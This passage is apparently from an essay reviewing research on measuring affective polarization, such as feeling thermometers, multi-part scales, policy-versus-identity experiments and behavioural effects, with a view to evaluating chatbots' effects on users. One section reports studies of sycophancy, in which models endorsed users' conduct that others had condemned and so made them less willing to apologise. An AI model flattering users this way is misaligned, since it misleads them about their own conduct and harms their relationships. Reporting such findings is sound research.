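Even when a survey asks about ordinary voters, people have to imagine what those voters are like. *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2022) tested how much this matters. Its survey of about 4,000 Americans in summer 2019 asked everyone to rate ordinary people, but described those people in twelve ways. Some participants rated plain "Republicans" and "Democrats". Others rated moderates, or conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats, who talked about politics rarely, occasionally or frequently.

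Another 550 participants described the typical member of each party instead of rating anyone. The researchers compared these descriptions with what participants said about themselves in a later round of the survey.

| | What people believed | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans | 69% | 38% |
| Frequently talk about politics | 64% | 27% |
| Both | 49% | 14% |

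Warmth ratings depended heavily on how opponents were described. Ideological opponents who often talked about politics got an average rating of 32. Moderates who occasionally talked about politics, the most common kind of partisan in the survey, got 47, and moderates who rarely did got 56, which is on the warm side of the scale. Most of the difference came from how often opponents talked about politics. Describing them as people who rarely did raised warmth by 19 points compared with giving no information about how often they did, while describing them as moderate had a much smaller effect.

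People rated plain "Republicans" or "Democrats" similarly to the ideological talkers. The two ratings differed by only 0.04 on an index from 0 to 1 that combined all four kinds of question. Druckman and colleagues had predicted no difference, and this one was statistically significant, but it was small enough to support their main point. Vague questions seem to make people picture an unusually ideological and vocal opponent.

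A rating of 56 isn't necessarily more accurate than a rating of 32. A moderate Republican who never mentions politics gives Ruth little to be hostile about, so her warmth toward him is weak evidence that she tolerates people who disagree with her. People also gave lower ratings to members of their own party who often talked about politics, so the questions partly measure irritation with political talk.

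The finding suggests another way warmth could rise in a chatbot evaluation. A chatbot could correct Ruth's belief about how many Republicans are committed conservatives, and she might feel warmer toward "Republicans" without liking committed conservatives any better. That would be a real improvement, since her hostility toward most Republicans rested on an error, but it differs from learning to get along with people who hold opposing views. An evaluator could distinguish the two by asking how she feels about a typical Republican and about a strongly conservative one.

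### People who disagree with you on an issue

Many conversations with chatbots concern an issue rather than a party, and many users support no party. An evaluator may therefore prefer to ask how warmly a user feels toward "people who disagree with you on immigration". This question matches the conversation more closely, but because it mentions the disagreement, it is harder to tell whether the user dislikes the people or just their view.

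The phrase "people who disagree with you" can also refer to different groups before and after the conversation. Suppose Ruth's agreement with admitting more immigrants falls from 70 to 45. The people who disagreed with her beforehand wanted fewer immigrants, and the people who disagree with her now want more. Her two ratings describe different people, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The evaluator can avoid this by naming the position, for instance "people who want less immigration", and using the same words both times. It would also make sense to ask about people who want more immigration, in case Ruth has begun to look down on her former allies.

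### One person in a private quarrel

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy and personal conflicts are sometimes close to what people mean when they worry that chatbots set users against each other. In the most realistic of the three, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

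The other two experiments, with 1,605 people in total, used imaginary conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants read a single reply, and the effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points on participants' belief that they were in the right and 1 to 1.5 points on their willingness to repair the relationship. Telling people that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made no significant difference to either measure. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

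None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between endorsement and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from disapproving chatbots making people more apologetic. Endorsement appears to be common in practice. On average, 11 models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of Reddit posts where the forum had condemned it.

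These results are worrying, but the questions about the conflict concerned the participant's own conduct and intentions, not her feelings toward a group. Someone can refuse to apologise to a sister she loves, and a person could become less willing to apologise to a Republican colleague over a missed deadline without thinking any worse of Republicans. To connect unwillingness to apologise with hostility toward the other side, researchers would need to study quarrels about politics and ask participants afterwards about the other person's side as a whole.

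### A scale with three parts

In *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, Campos and Federico (2025) tried to replace the standard instruments, which were developed piecemeal, with a scale based on a theory. They divide affective polarization into three parts. Othering is the belief that the two parties' supporters are fundamentally different. Aversion is disliking and avoiding the other party's supporters. Moralization is the belief that one's own party identity rests on basic ideas of right and wrong.

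Each part has three statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The appendix to *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* gives the full wording. For Ruth, one othering statement would be "Republicans live in a different world from us Democrats". One aversion statement would be about whether she would want to stop spending time with a friend who turned out to be a Republican, and one moralization statement would be "My identity as a Democrat is rooted in moral principles".

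Campos and Federico gave 45 statements to 500 Americans. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, to choose the 20 that best represented the scale's three parts. They then tested these on samples of 501, 1,346 and 2,004 people and cut the list to nine. In all three samples, a model with three related parts fitted the answers better than one with a single dimension. Answers to the statements within each part were consistent with one another, and the scale worked similarly for Democrats and Republicans, so researchers can compare their scores.

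The three parts were related but far from interchangeable. Othering correlated with aversion at 0.50 to 0.55 and with moralization at 0.53 to 0.60, while aversion and moralization correlated at only about 0.25. Many people see their party as a moral cause and are still happy to have friends in the other party.

People who scored higher on the full scale also tended to have a larger gap between their warmth toward the two parties, as one would expect if the scale measures something similar. But in the sample of 1,346, aversion had no relation to that gap once the researchers took the other two parts of the scale into account. This resembles the weak link between thermometers and social distance, probably because the aversion part of the final scale is largely a social distance measure. In the original set of 45 statements, those about friendship grouped with aversion, while those about whether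 opponents are trustworthy, selfish or warm mostly grouped with othering.

Compared with the thermometer, the scale mainly adds a way to tell different kinds of antagonism apart. The distinction seems to matter, because aversion was the part most consistently associated with support for anti-democratic acts, even after Campos and Federico controlled for thermometer ratings. But all of this evidence is correlational, and they did not try to change anyone's score. A ten-minute conversation may not shift how Ruth feels about keeping a Republican friend, so a null result on aversion might only mean that people's answers to the statements change slowly.

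Moralization also fits this purpose poorly, because its statements are all about a person's own party. If a chatbot led Ruth to see being a Democrat as a moral matter, her total would rise even if she felt no worse about Republicans. An evaluator interested in hostility should report aversion and othering separately and leave the total aside. Campos and Federico likewise advise researchers to look at the parts as well as the total. Naming the exact scale also helps, because *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* presents a different instrument with the same name, whose parts are social distance, aversion and incivility.

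### When one score combines two feelings

The usual affective polarization score, which subtracts warmth toward the other party from warmth toward one's own, has a simpler form of the same difficulty. A user who initially rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a score of 60. The table shows how this score could change.

| What happens | Own party | Other party | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
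| Before the conversation | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Warmer toward the other party | 80 | 26 | 54 |
| Cooler toward own party | 74 | 20 | 54 |
| Cooler toward both | 70 | 16 | 54 |
| Warmer toward both | 86 | 26 | 60 |

The score falls by six points in three of the rows, but hostility falls in only one of them, where the user's warmth toward the other party rises to 26. When she cools only toward her own party, she is less enthusiastic about it but no less hostile to the other. When she cools toward both, she becomes more hostile even though the score improves. If she warms to both equally, the score doesn't change, and an evaluator would miss the reduction in hostility.

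Something like the pattern in the "cooler toward both" row occurred in the United States between 2012 and 2016. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* notes that a widely used index of affective polarization fell over that period. Americans' hostility toward the other party had grown, but their fondness for their own party had dropped by more.

Researchers subtract people's ratings of the other side from their ratings of their own side because, as Druckman and Levendusky explain, this corrects for some people rating everything high and others rating everything low. The subtraction adds little in a randomized experiment, because random assignment already spreads these habits evenly across the groups, and the researcher can also adjust for each person's rating before the conversation.

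### Countries with more than two parties

In a country with ten parties, it is less clear who the other side is. Researchers have proposed several ways to adapt the score. One is to subtract the average warmth toward all other parties from a person's warmth toward their own. Another is to subtract only the average for parties outside their own party's bloc, on the view that a voter need not regard a coalition partner as an opponent.

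A third, by the political scientist Markus Wagner, measures how widely a person's feelings are spread across the parties and gives larger parties more weight:

$$\text{spread}_i = \sqrt{\sum_{p} v_p\,(w_{ip} - \bar{w}_i)^2}$$

Here $w_{ip}$ is person $i$'s warmth toward party $p$, $v_p$ is the party's share of the vote, and $\bar{w}_i$ is the person's average warmth, weighted by those shares. The formula doesn't require a person to have their own party, so it also works for people without one.

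Suppose a voter supports party A and rates it 80, its ally B 60 and their rival C 10. A has 40% of the vote, and B and C have 30% each. Subtracting the average rating of B and C from A's rating gives 45, while subtracting only C's rating gives 70. The standard deviation of the three ratings, weighted by vote share, is 29.3. Scores from different formulas are therefore not comparable, even when they are based on the same ratings.

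Like the difference score, the spread can fall without any reduction in hostility. If the voter's warmth toward C rises from 10 to 16, the spread falls to 26.7. If her warmth toward A drops from 80 to 74 instead, the spread falls to 27.2, almost the same result, though she is no less hostile.

*Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* reports a 2020 survey of 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands, in which the spread correlated with dislike of other parties and their voters at only 0.10 to 0.19. People with more dislike or greater social distance were less satisfied with democracy, but people with a wider spread were not. The study recommends that researchers interested in the harmful side of political conflict measure dislike and social distance.

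Anyone measuring hostility also has to choose which parties to ask about. The Dutch parliament had 17 at the time, and the researchers asked about the ten largest because they feared people would answer a longer list carelessly. *Measuring affective polarization in multiparty systems* describes surveys that stop at nine and notes that there is no established, evidence-based way to choose the parties. To measure social distance, the Belgian and Dutch survey asked about voters of each respondent's three least-liked parties.

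An evaluator of chatbots could have participants name their least-liked party before the conversation. Regression toward the mean would then be a concern, so the control group would have to choose its party in the same way.

The American finding about parties and voters may not hold unchanged in other countries. *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization across Countries?* (2023) compared ten countries and found that people's feelings toward other parties were associated with feelings toward those parties' supporters, but more strongly in some countries than in others. An evaluation outside the United States should therefore measure both.

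## Whether dislike can be told apart from disagreement

Ruth's rating of 30 for the Republican Party may reflect disagreement with its policies rather than hostility toward its supporters. Rewording the question won't settle this, because someone who rates "Republican voters" still knows roughly what those voters want. Huddy and Yair (2021) sort explanations of partisan dislike into policy-based and group-based ones. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that observers accepted the emotional account of polarization too quickly.

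### The objection, step by step

The case against treating warmth as a separate outcome goes like this:

1. Ruth hears that a man is a Republican and infers his views on immigration, abortion and guns.
2. She thinks those views are wrong and feels colder toward people who hold them.
3. So she rates him coldly, even if she has no feelings about Republicans as a group.
4. Her cold rating therefore doesn't show hostility to the group, and a study that reports opinion and warmth as two outcomes may be reporting disagreement twice.

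Orr and Huber (2020) point out in *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States* that most Americans who know only a candidate's party can guess where the candidate stands on issues from abortion to taxes. Guesses about ordinary voters are less reliable, since many Democrats hold moderate or conservative positions and many Republicans hold moderate or liberal ones. But people can still dislike a neighbour for positions they wrongly assume he holds.

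This inference could produce a lot of apparent hostility. Suppose Ruth feels 30 points colder toward anyone who wants fewer immigrants and doesn't care about party. If she believes that 90% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats want fewer immigrants, she will rate an unknown Republican (0.9 − 0.2) × 30 = 21 points below an unknown Democrat, which would look like partisan hostility to a researcher.

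By the same arithmetic, dislike of a party can look to a researcher like disagreement over policy. Suppose Ruth feels 30 points colder toward Republicans than toward Democrats and doesn't care about immigration policy. She hears that a stranger wants fewer immigrants. If there are as many Republicans as Democrats, the chance that he is a Republican is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. For a stranger who wants more immigrants, it is 11%. She will therefore rate the man who wants fewer about 21 points lower.

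### The case for identity

On the identity account, Ruth's attachment to the Democrats makes her dislike Republicans even when they want similar things to her. Druckman and Levy (2021) review the evidence for this in *Affective Polarization in the American Public*. Attachment to a party tends to last through life, even through wars and recessions, and scholars have compared partisans to sports fans. In an experiment by Leonie Huddy and colleagues, partisans reacted more strongly to election victories than to policy victories. This fits the identity account, but an election decides many policies at once, so someone who cared only about policy might react the same way.

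People also misjudge the makeup of the other party. Americans in a study by Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood estimated that 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, when the true figure in the sample was about 6%. Such errors predicted how socially distant people felt from the other party. A Republican who makes this mistake may be reacting to who he thinks Democrats are, and hardly at all to tax policy. Iyengar and Westwood report in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015) that hostility toward the other party is automatic in voters' minds and that polarization by party is as strong as polarization by race.

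The most direct evidence comes from people whose political labels don't match their positions. Scientific American describes survey research in which, on each of six issues, calling oneself a liberal or a conservative predicted affective polarization better than one's position did. Conservatives who held very liberal positions still tended to feel cold toward liberals. Disagreement on those six issues seems unlikely to explain that coldness.

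Disagreement might still explain some of the dislike. The six issues did not cover everything people care about, and a conservative with liberal views on all six may disagree strongly with liberals about a seventh. One question measures a person's label fairly well, but no short list of questions covers all of their politics, so comparisons of this kind are biased towards finding that the label matters more. Strong partisans are also not always hostile to the other party, and Bankert and Zingher (2026) note in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* that scholars increasingly recognize this.

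### Describing a stranger

Party and position go together in real people, so surveys can't separate them. Researchers can do so with a vignette experiment, in which they pick a fictional person's features at random and participants read a short description of that person before rating them.

Orr and Huber ran three such experiments. A participant might read about a South Carolinian who enjoys watching sports, is a Democrat and thinks the government should make it easier to buy a gun. Some participants learned only the person's party, some only a policy position, and some both. Stating a position should remove much of the party label's effect if participants use the label to infer positions, but not if the label matters in itself.

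When participants saw only party or only a policy position, sharing a party raised warmth about 71% as much as sharing a position. When they saw both, the effect of party fell by about 52% and the effect of policy by only about 10%. For example, if a shared position alone added 10 points of warmth, a shared party alone would add about 7. With both shown, the position would add about 9 points and the party about 3.4.

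| What the participant learns | Effect of a shared party | Effect of a shared position |
|---|---|---|
| Party or position alone | 7.1 | 10 |
| Both together | 3.4 | 9 |

In this example, Ruth would feel about 5.6 points warmer toward a Republican who agrees with her than toward a Democrat who doesn't. Orr and Huber's participants also preferred members of the other party who agreed with them to members of their own party who didn't. This held in both parties, on issues including immigration, guns, welfare and abortion. Even the strongest partisans relied mainly on policy when they knew both a person's party and policy position.

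One of the experiments asked some participants how excited they would be if their daughter married the person, and the results were almost identical. Orr and Huber also asked people to imagine seating guests at a friend's wedding and to choose three things to learn about each guest so that everyone would have a good time. Most wanted to know things like a guest's hobby or how the guest knew the couple, while about 20% asked for the guest's political party. When people could also ask for policy views, requests for party fell by 30%, which suggests that some people had wanted to know a guest's party in order to guess the guest's views.

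The remaining 3.4 points in the table are an effect of party, but they don't prove that people dislike the group itself, because the description gives a person's position on only one issue. Ruth may reasonably assume that a Republican who agrees with her about immigration disagrees with her about abortion.

### Describing a candidate

In *Policy over party* (2021), Lelkes asked partisans from an online panel to rate their warmth toward a political candidate instead of ordinary people. They read about William Richardson, a fictional 53-year-old businessman. Of these partisans, 1,526 rated a candidate from their own side and 4,272 rated one from the other side. The control groups read only his biography, while other groups also learned his party, his positions or both. Lelkes took the extreme positions from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mike Lee, and the moderate ones from Senators Joe Manchin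 and Susan Collins.

| What participants learned besides the biography | Candidate from own side | Candidate from other side |
|---|---|---|
| Party only | +4.35 | −10.15 |
| Extreme positions only | +14.59 | −24.99 |
| Moderate positions only | −7.64 | +1.50 (not significant) |

Compared with the biography alone, extreme positions changed participants' warmth toward candidates on their own side about three and a half times as much as the party label did, and toward those on the other side two and a half times as much. Adding the label to the positions made no further difference.

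That last result is less decisive than it looks. The extreme Republican version of Richardson strongly opposes government-run health care, wants to ban federal funding for abortions and rejects amnesty for people who entered the country illegally. Anyone who follows American politics can tell his party from these positions, and so would learn nothing new from the label. The design compares a vague description with a detailed one at least as much as it compares party with policy.

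The differences between participants are more informative. People without strong policy views barely reacted to the candidate's positions, while the most ideologically extreme participants rated an extreme candidate from the other side about 25 points lower than neutral participants did. This fits the policy account well, because people who disagreed more with the candidate felt colder toward them. It is not conclusive, because people with extreme ideologies are often strong partisans too.

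Unlike a neighbour, a senator who wants fewer immigrants can vote on immigration law, so Ruth has a practical reason to feel cold toward him. Lelkes acknowledges that a thermometer rating of a candidate may measure something other than emotional attachment, such as how useful the voter expects the candidate to be.

### When a position is also a badge

Lelkes co-wrote the 2012 article that launched the study of affective polarization, so *Policy over party* conflicted with some of his earlier work. His next paper on the question moved back toward identity as the explanation. In *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, Dias and Lelkes (2022) used a nationally representative survey and four preregistered experiments to argue that earlier researchers had chosen policy positions that also signaled party membership.

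In the survey, people could easily tell the parties apart on the issues earlier studies had used. Dias and Lelkes therefore compared these "party-branded" positions with "unbranded" ones, which concerned issues of similar prominence but didn't reveal a party. Both kinds create disagreement, but only branded positions also signal which side someone is on. If disagreement caused the dislike, both kinds should weaken the effect of the party label about equally.

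Branded positions, meaning those associated with a party, nearly erased the party label's effect on how participants felt about the person, while unbranded positions reduced it by around a third on feeling thermometers. The gap was especially wide among strong partisans. In a further experiment, the researchers tied unbranded positions to a party at random, and these positions then had similar effects to branded ones. Positions that went against the person's own party weakened the label's effect most.

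This last finding suggests a different reading of Orr and Huber's pro-gun Democrat. Ruth may feel cold toward him because she thinks he is wrong about guns, or because he seems to her a bad Democrat. Someone who favors the policy explanation could reply that his view on guns makes her suspect he is wrong about other things. Dias and Lelkes tested this and found that dislike of people with disloyal positions did not come from guesses about their other positions.

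The random pairing is clever, but it can fail to separate dislike from disagreement. If Ruth learns that Republicans support an obscure farming rule, she may conclude that the rule is probably bad, since she distrusts their judgment on most other things. She would then disagree with the rule's supporters more than before, so the pairing would have changed her disagreement as well as the party label.

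Dias and Lelkes conclude that party identity is the main mechanism, but their results are also consistent with a substantial role for policy. Policy had a larger total effect on thermometer ratings than party did, counting every route by which policy could work. The two had about equal effects on social closeness.

Lilla Orr and Gregory Huber returned to the dispute in a 2023 paper with Anthony Fowler. They argued that researchers can hardly change what participants believe about someone's party without also changing what they believe about his positions, and vice versa. They also noted that people choose their party for substantive reasons. If Ruth is a Democrat largely because of what Democrats want to do, she has never had a party identity separate from policy. When party loyalty and policy agreement conflicted, partisans in their study cared much more about policy agreement.

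### Other ways around the problem

If participants can infer a party from a position, one solution is to tell all of them the party and then add a position that doesn't fit it. Clifford, Simas and Suh, in *The policy basis of group sentiments* (2024), did this with social groups in three experiments on 1,041, 1,318 and 1,457 American adults. In one, all participants read that Vietnamese Americans leaned Republican, by 42% to 28%. Half also read that 74% of Vietnamese Americans support stricter gun control.

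Participants who strongly favoured gun control then rated the group 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who strongly opposed it rated the group 0.08 lower. The results were similar for Catholics and transgender rights and for Mormons and environmental rules. In the Vietnamese American experiment, the extra sentence also shifted beliefs about how Republican the group was by about four points. However, the effect of agreement barely changed when Clifford and colleagues accounted for party signals.

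Their outcome measure is somewhat suspect because it averaged three questions, one of which asked how well the group shares the participant's values. Someone who has just learned that Mormons agree with her about the environment should give a higher answer to that question whether or not she likes Mormons any better. When the researchers looked only at how favourably people felt toward the group, the pattern was the same but the effects were weaker. Clifford and colleagues also say that their design can't show whether party or policy matters more.

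For the research poster *Policy, Not Partisanship, Drives Affective Polarization*, Grady Anderson of Florida State University randomly sampled 50 policies from a population of 261 and showed 2,822 people six vignettes each. Party was never more important than policy in producing warmth or coldness, and the balance between them depended on how important the participant considered the policy. The random sampling makes it harder to attribute the policy results to a few badly chosen issues, but many of the sampled policies may still signal which party a person supports.

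Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans, who have two large parties with well-known platforms. *Politically motivated interpersonal biases* reports experiments in a party system without stable loyalties. People there were less willing to talk with someone, and trusted them less in a game, when that person supported a different party or disagreed with them on issues. In this setting, party differences had the larger effect.

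On balance, the American vignette studies are stronger evidence that policy positions affect how people feel about others than that group identity has no effect. Learning a person's position changes how people feel about him even when they already know his party, which would not be expected if their feelings depended only on group membership. But no experiment has fully separated the effects of policy and party.

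### Hard cases

A neighbour tells Ruth that migrants who drown crossing the Rio Grande had it coming, and her warmth rating for him drops to 5. On the policy account, his opinion caused the drop, which is true. But she also can't stand him, so it would be odd to say that her rating only records a disagreement.

The vignette studies mostly support the claim that people feel cold toward others because of the positions those others hold. It doesn't follow, as the objection assumes, that the cold rating measures disagreement instead of dislike. Orr and Huber conclude that common measures may capture "programmatic conflict more so than social identity-based partisan hostility", which concerns where hostility comes from. Someone evaluating a chatbot mainly wants to know how much hostility there is and whether the chatbot added to it. If the chatbot made Ruth despise Republicans by persuading her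 that their immigration policy is monstrous, it added to her hostility even though the cause was a disagreement about policy.

Coldness toward this neighbour may even be the right response. It would be a concern if Ruth extended it to every Republican on the street, and some measures of hostility won't show why she does. Campos and Federico, for example, deliberately leave open what makes the other party seem different, so that partisans can "fill in the blanks". If Ruth agrees that Republicans live in a different world, she may have in mind their views on drowning migrants or their taste in music.

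Some opinions are also judgments of people. Suppose a chatbot lowers Ruth's agreement with admitting more immigrants from 70 to 58. It may have told her about overloaded courts, or it may have convinced her that immigrants are criminals. Her score would be 58 in both cases, but in the second she would have become hostile to immigrants. Her rating of how warmly she feels toward Republicans wouldn't show this hostility and might even rise.

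The evaluator would need to ask about attitudes toward immigrants separately. Even then, it could be unclear whether those attitudes or the policy views changed first. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier research in which attitudes toward Latinos affected support for immigration, but their own experiments show that policy views can also affect attitudes toward groups.

Measured dislike also depends on which opposing group people are asked about. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* describes an experiment in which partisans who saw opposing news became colder toward people with different views on immigration than the control group did, but not significantly more negative toward the opposing party or ideology. A researcher who asked only about the party would have missed the change, though some of the coldness may have been toward the views themselves.

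A user could come to agree with her opponents and still dislike them. Ruth's agreement might fall to 30, about where she believes Republicans stand, while her warmth toward them stays at 30. This looks like clear support for identity as the explanation of her dislike, and the conservatives who held liberal positions but felt cold toward liberals seem to be real examples.

But Ruth has changed her mind about only one issue. She may still disagree with Republicans about abortion, guns and taxes, and the policy account doesn't predict that a single concession would make her like them. A stronger test would need a user who agreed with the other side on nearly everything she cared about, and a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to produce that much agreement.

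### What each account predicts

On the policy account, warmth depends on the distance between a person's own position and the position she believes the other side holds. For a single issue:

$$w = a - b\,|x - p|$$

Here $w$ is Ruth's warmth toward Republicans, $x$ is her own position and $p$ is where she thinks Republicans stand. The constant $a$ is the warmth she would feel if she thought they agreed with her, and $b$ is how much her warmth falls with each point of disagreement. On the identity account, her warmth depends mostly on how she sees the two groups, so $x$ can change while $w$ stays the same.

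| What happens in the conversation | If dislike follows positions | If dislike follows identity |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth moves toward the Republican position | Warmth rises | Little or no change |
| Ruth learns that Republicans are closer to her position than she thought | Warmth rises | Little or no change |
| Ruth hears that Republicans are selfish, and nothing about policy | Little or no change | Warmth falls |

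If people dislike the other side because of its positions, opinion change and hostility should usually move together in experiments, and an evaluator could predict some of a chatbot's effect on warmth toward that side from its effect on opinion. If the dislike comes from group identity, a chatbot could change people's policy views without making them any friendlier to the other side, or make them more hostile while their views stay the same.

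Under the policy account, Ruth's warmth toward Republicans can also change without her opinion changing, because she may revise her belief about where Republicans stand while keeping her own position. A rise in warmth alone therefore doesn't prove the identity account. An evaluator would also have to measure perceived position, as Kim and colleagues did in a chatbot experiment that varied party and stance independently. If Ruth's warmth and opinion change together, that doesn't prove the policy account either, because a chatbot that described a Republican family's worries sympathetically might affect each through a separate process.

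Small effects make the two accounts even harder to tell apart. Suppose disagreement lowers Ruth's warmth toward Republicans by 40 points, spread equally over ten issues, so that immigration accounts for 4 points. If she starts at 70 on immigration, believes that Republicans stand at 30 and moves 12 points toward them, she has closed 12/40 of the distance and should feel 1.2 points warmer. That is well within the margin of error for the invented experiment with 500 people per group. With the same spread of answers, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting such a change, or fewer if they adjusted for earlier ratings. A typical study that found a clear shift in opinion and no change in warmth would therefore be consistent with both accounts.

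## Whether warmth scores predict how people act

People mostly worry about Ruth's coldness toward Republicans, whether it comes from policy or identity, because of what it might lead her to do. Evaluators who treat a rise in warmth as an improvement often assume that she will then be less willing to discriminate against Republicans, excuse undemocratic conduct by Democrats or support political violence. A feeling thermometer measures none of these. If the assumption is wrong, a chatbot that raises Ruth's warmth from 30 to 40 may have changed little besides her answer to one survey question.

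Researchers disagree about whether warmth scores predict how people act. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* notes that some scholars expect hostility to have dire consequences, while others doubt that it weakens support for democratic norms, such as accepting an election loss.

### What goes along with cold feelings

The best survey evidence linking warmth scores to democratic norms is in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021). One norm they studied was support for constitutional protections, such as limits on executive power. According to Druckman and Levy's summary, polarized partisans opposed these protections when their own party was in power and supported them when it was not.

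That is worrying, since a limit on power does little good if people drop it whenever it constrains their own side. It also means that an evaluator can't predict even the direction of the effect from a warmth score without knowing who governs. Under a Republican president, Ruth's hostility would go with stronger support for limits on his power. This may be why an earlier version of the paper, *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Support for Democratic Norms?*, concluded that polarization "does not necessarily undermine" that support.

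The survey evidence linking warmth scores to support for violence is weaker. Druckman and Levy cite work by Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, who did not find the expected link between thermometer ratings and support for partisan violence. In another study they cite, hostile partisans were more likely to want the other party investigated for corruption, but no more likely to support using tear gas on protesters from the other side.

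The evidence that party affects how people treat each other in everyday life is much better. In one study that Druckman and Levy review, college students avoided roommates from the other party about as strongly as roommates described as "not at all clean and tidy". In another, researchers sent job applications in a liberal and a conservative county, and applicants who had belonged to the locally unpopular party got fewer callbacks than applicants with no stated party. Online workers charged 6.5% less for copy-editing when the customer shared their party than when the customer had none, though this looks more like loyalty than hostility. *Tribalism in America*, which had 1,210 Americans play money games in May 2019, found more partisan bias than similar studies had found during the Obama years.

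As Druckman and Levy point out, almost none of these studies measured warmth. The studies therefore can't show that employers who rejected an applicant felt colder toward the applicant's party than employers who called back. This discrimination may also predate the recent growth in partisan dislike. The studies show that partisans discriminate, but an evaluator needs to know whether people would discriminate less if their thermometer ratings of the other party rose.

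Druckman and several colleagues measured people's hostility toward the other party before the COVID-19 pandemic and found that it predicted their support for measures such as stay-at-home orders in spring 2020. Hostile Republicans supported these measures less than other Republicans did, while hostile Democrats supported them more than other Democrats did. The link disappeared in areas with many cases, where people presumably had a more pressing reason to think about the virus. Views on lockdowns could not have caused hostility measured before the pandemic, but a third factor, such as heavy use of partisan media, could still have caused both.

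### Changing warmth and looking for consequences

A more direct test is to change the warmth of randomly chosen people and measure what else changes. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) did this in five survey experiments with 12,341 participants in total, reported in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*

Four of the experiments used a trust game in which a player from the other party decided how much money to send to the participant. Some participants had partners who sent a large share in all three rounds, and others had partners who sent nothing. The game led participants to believe that their own party was the main reason for this treatment. The fifth experiment instead corrected common misperceptions about the other party and had participants reflect on a friendship with one of its members.

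These experiences changed feelings toward the other party by an amount the researchers equate with three decades of change in affective polarization. People who had met generous partners also said they would be less uncomfortable dealing with the other party's supporters. But they were no more supportive of democratic norms or bipartisanship, and their estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths under President Trump did not change.

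Two of the experiments tested accountability, meaning voters' willingness to hold their own side's politicians responsible. Participants saw how their actual member of Congress had voted on three issues. If hostility leads people to overlook votes they dislike, participants with warmer feelings should have reacted more strongly to those votes, but they did not.

Broockman and colleagues' explanation is that people judging a real politician can also consider other things, such as the economy or the politician's positions. A vague hypothetical question includes none of this information, so general feelings about the parties influence the answer more. If they are right, abstract survey questions make warmth look more important than it is. AI persuasion experiments, covered in the next section, have also found gaps between attitudes and actions.

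The experiments' main weakness for evaluating chatbots is that they mostly succeeded in reducing hostility, not in increasing it. A chatbot that makes users more hostile is more alarming, and its effects may not be the reverse of those found when hostility falls. Druckman and Levy add that hostility normally develops over years of media use and social life, so a few rounds of a game may be a poor substitute. The experiments are strong evidence that a brief increase in warmth does little for democratic norms in the United States, but I would not conclude from them that decades of growing dislike have been harmless.

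### Conversations with a real opponent

Santoro and Broockman (2022) studied the closest human equivalent of a friendly chatbot conversation in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*. They paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about ten minutes. In the first study, 478 people discussed their idea of a perfect day, but only some learned beforehand that their partner supported the other party. Those who knew ended up 9 points warmer toward the other party's voters than those who didn't (*d* = 0.34). Three months later, the difference had vanished (*d* = −0.02).

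A second study, with 338 people, added two political topics. The perfect-day conversation again increased warmth (*d* = 0.41). Asking people what they liked about their own party, or what they disliked about the other one, had no statistically significant effect on warmth. Participants who explained what they liked about their own party also felt less listened to.

Conversations in which people complained about the other party went somewhat better than one might expect. They lasted longest and left participants more convinced that talking across party lines is important. The researchers listened to some of the recordings and found that many participants had agreed with criticisms of their own party. Policy views may also have moved toward the other side, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

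It is too early to conclude that chatbots should avoid disagreement. The political prompts made people talk about their party loyalties, and a conversation about a single issue might have gone differently. The participants were also unusually willing to have a video call with a stranger.

Santoro and Broockman explain why warmth might fail to affect democratic attitudes. Ruth would first have to feel warmer toward Republican voters, then extend that warmth to Republican politicians, and then let it affect her votes or her views on democratic rules. In their studies, the warmth did not reliably extend to politicians. The first study also found no improvement in outcomes such as people's willingness to reject a candidate from their own party who had violated democratic norms.

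These null results are weaker evidence than Broockman and colleagues' because the samples were small. Suppose raising warmth by one standard deviation improves support for norms by 0.3 standard deviations. A conversation that raises warmth by 0.34 would then improve it by only about 0.1. The standard errors for the main outcomes were as large as 0.1, so a study of this size would usually miss such an effect.

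### Twenty-five treatments compared

Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tested 25 ways of reducing hostility on 32,059 American partisans. They chose the treatments from 252 proposals by academics and practitioners. Participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer and divided 50 cents with one of them. The researchers combined these two results into a measure of partisan animosity, and asked separately about undemocratic practices, violence and other outcomes.

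In the money game, people in the control group gave an average of 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents. Treatments that raised warmth more also tended to raise giving more (correlation 0.83). This is good evidence that changes in warmth scores are related to how people act, though only 50 cents was at stake and some people may have been generous because they guessed what the researchers wanted. One of the chatbot experiments covered later also includes a choice that requires people to give something up.

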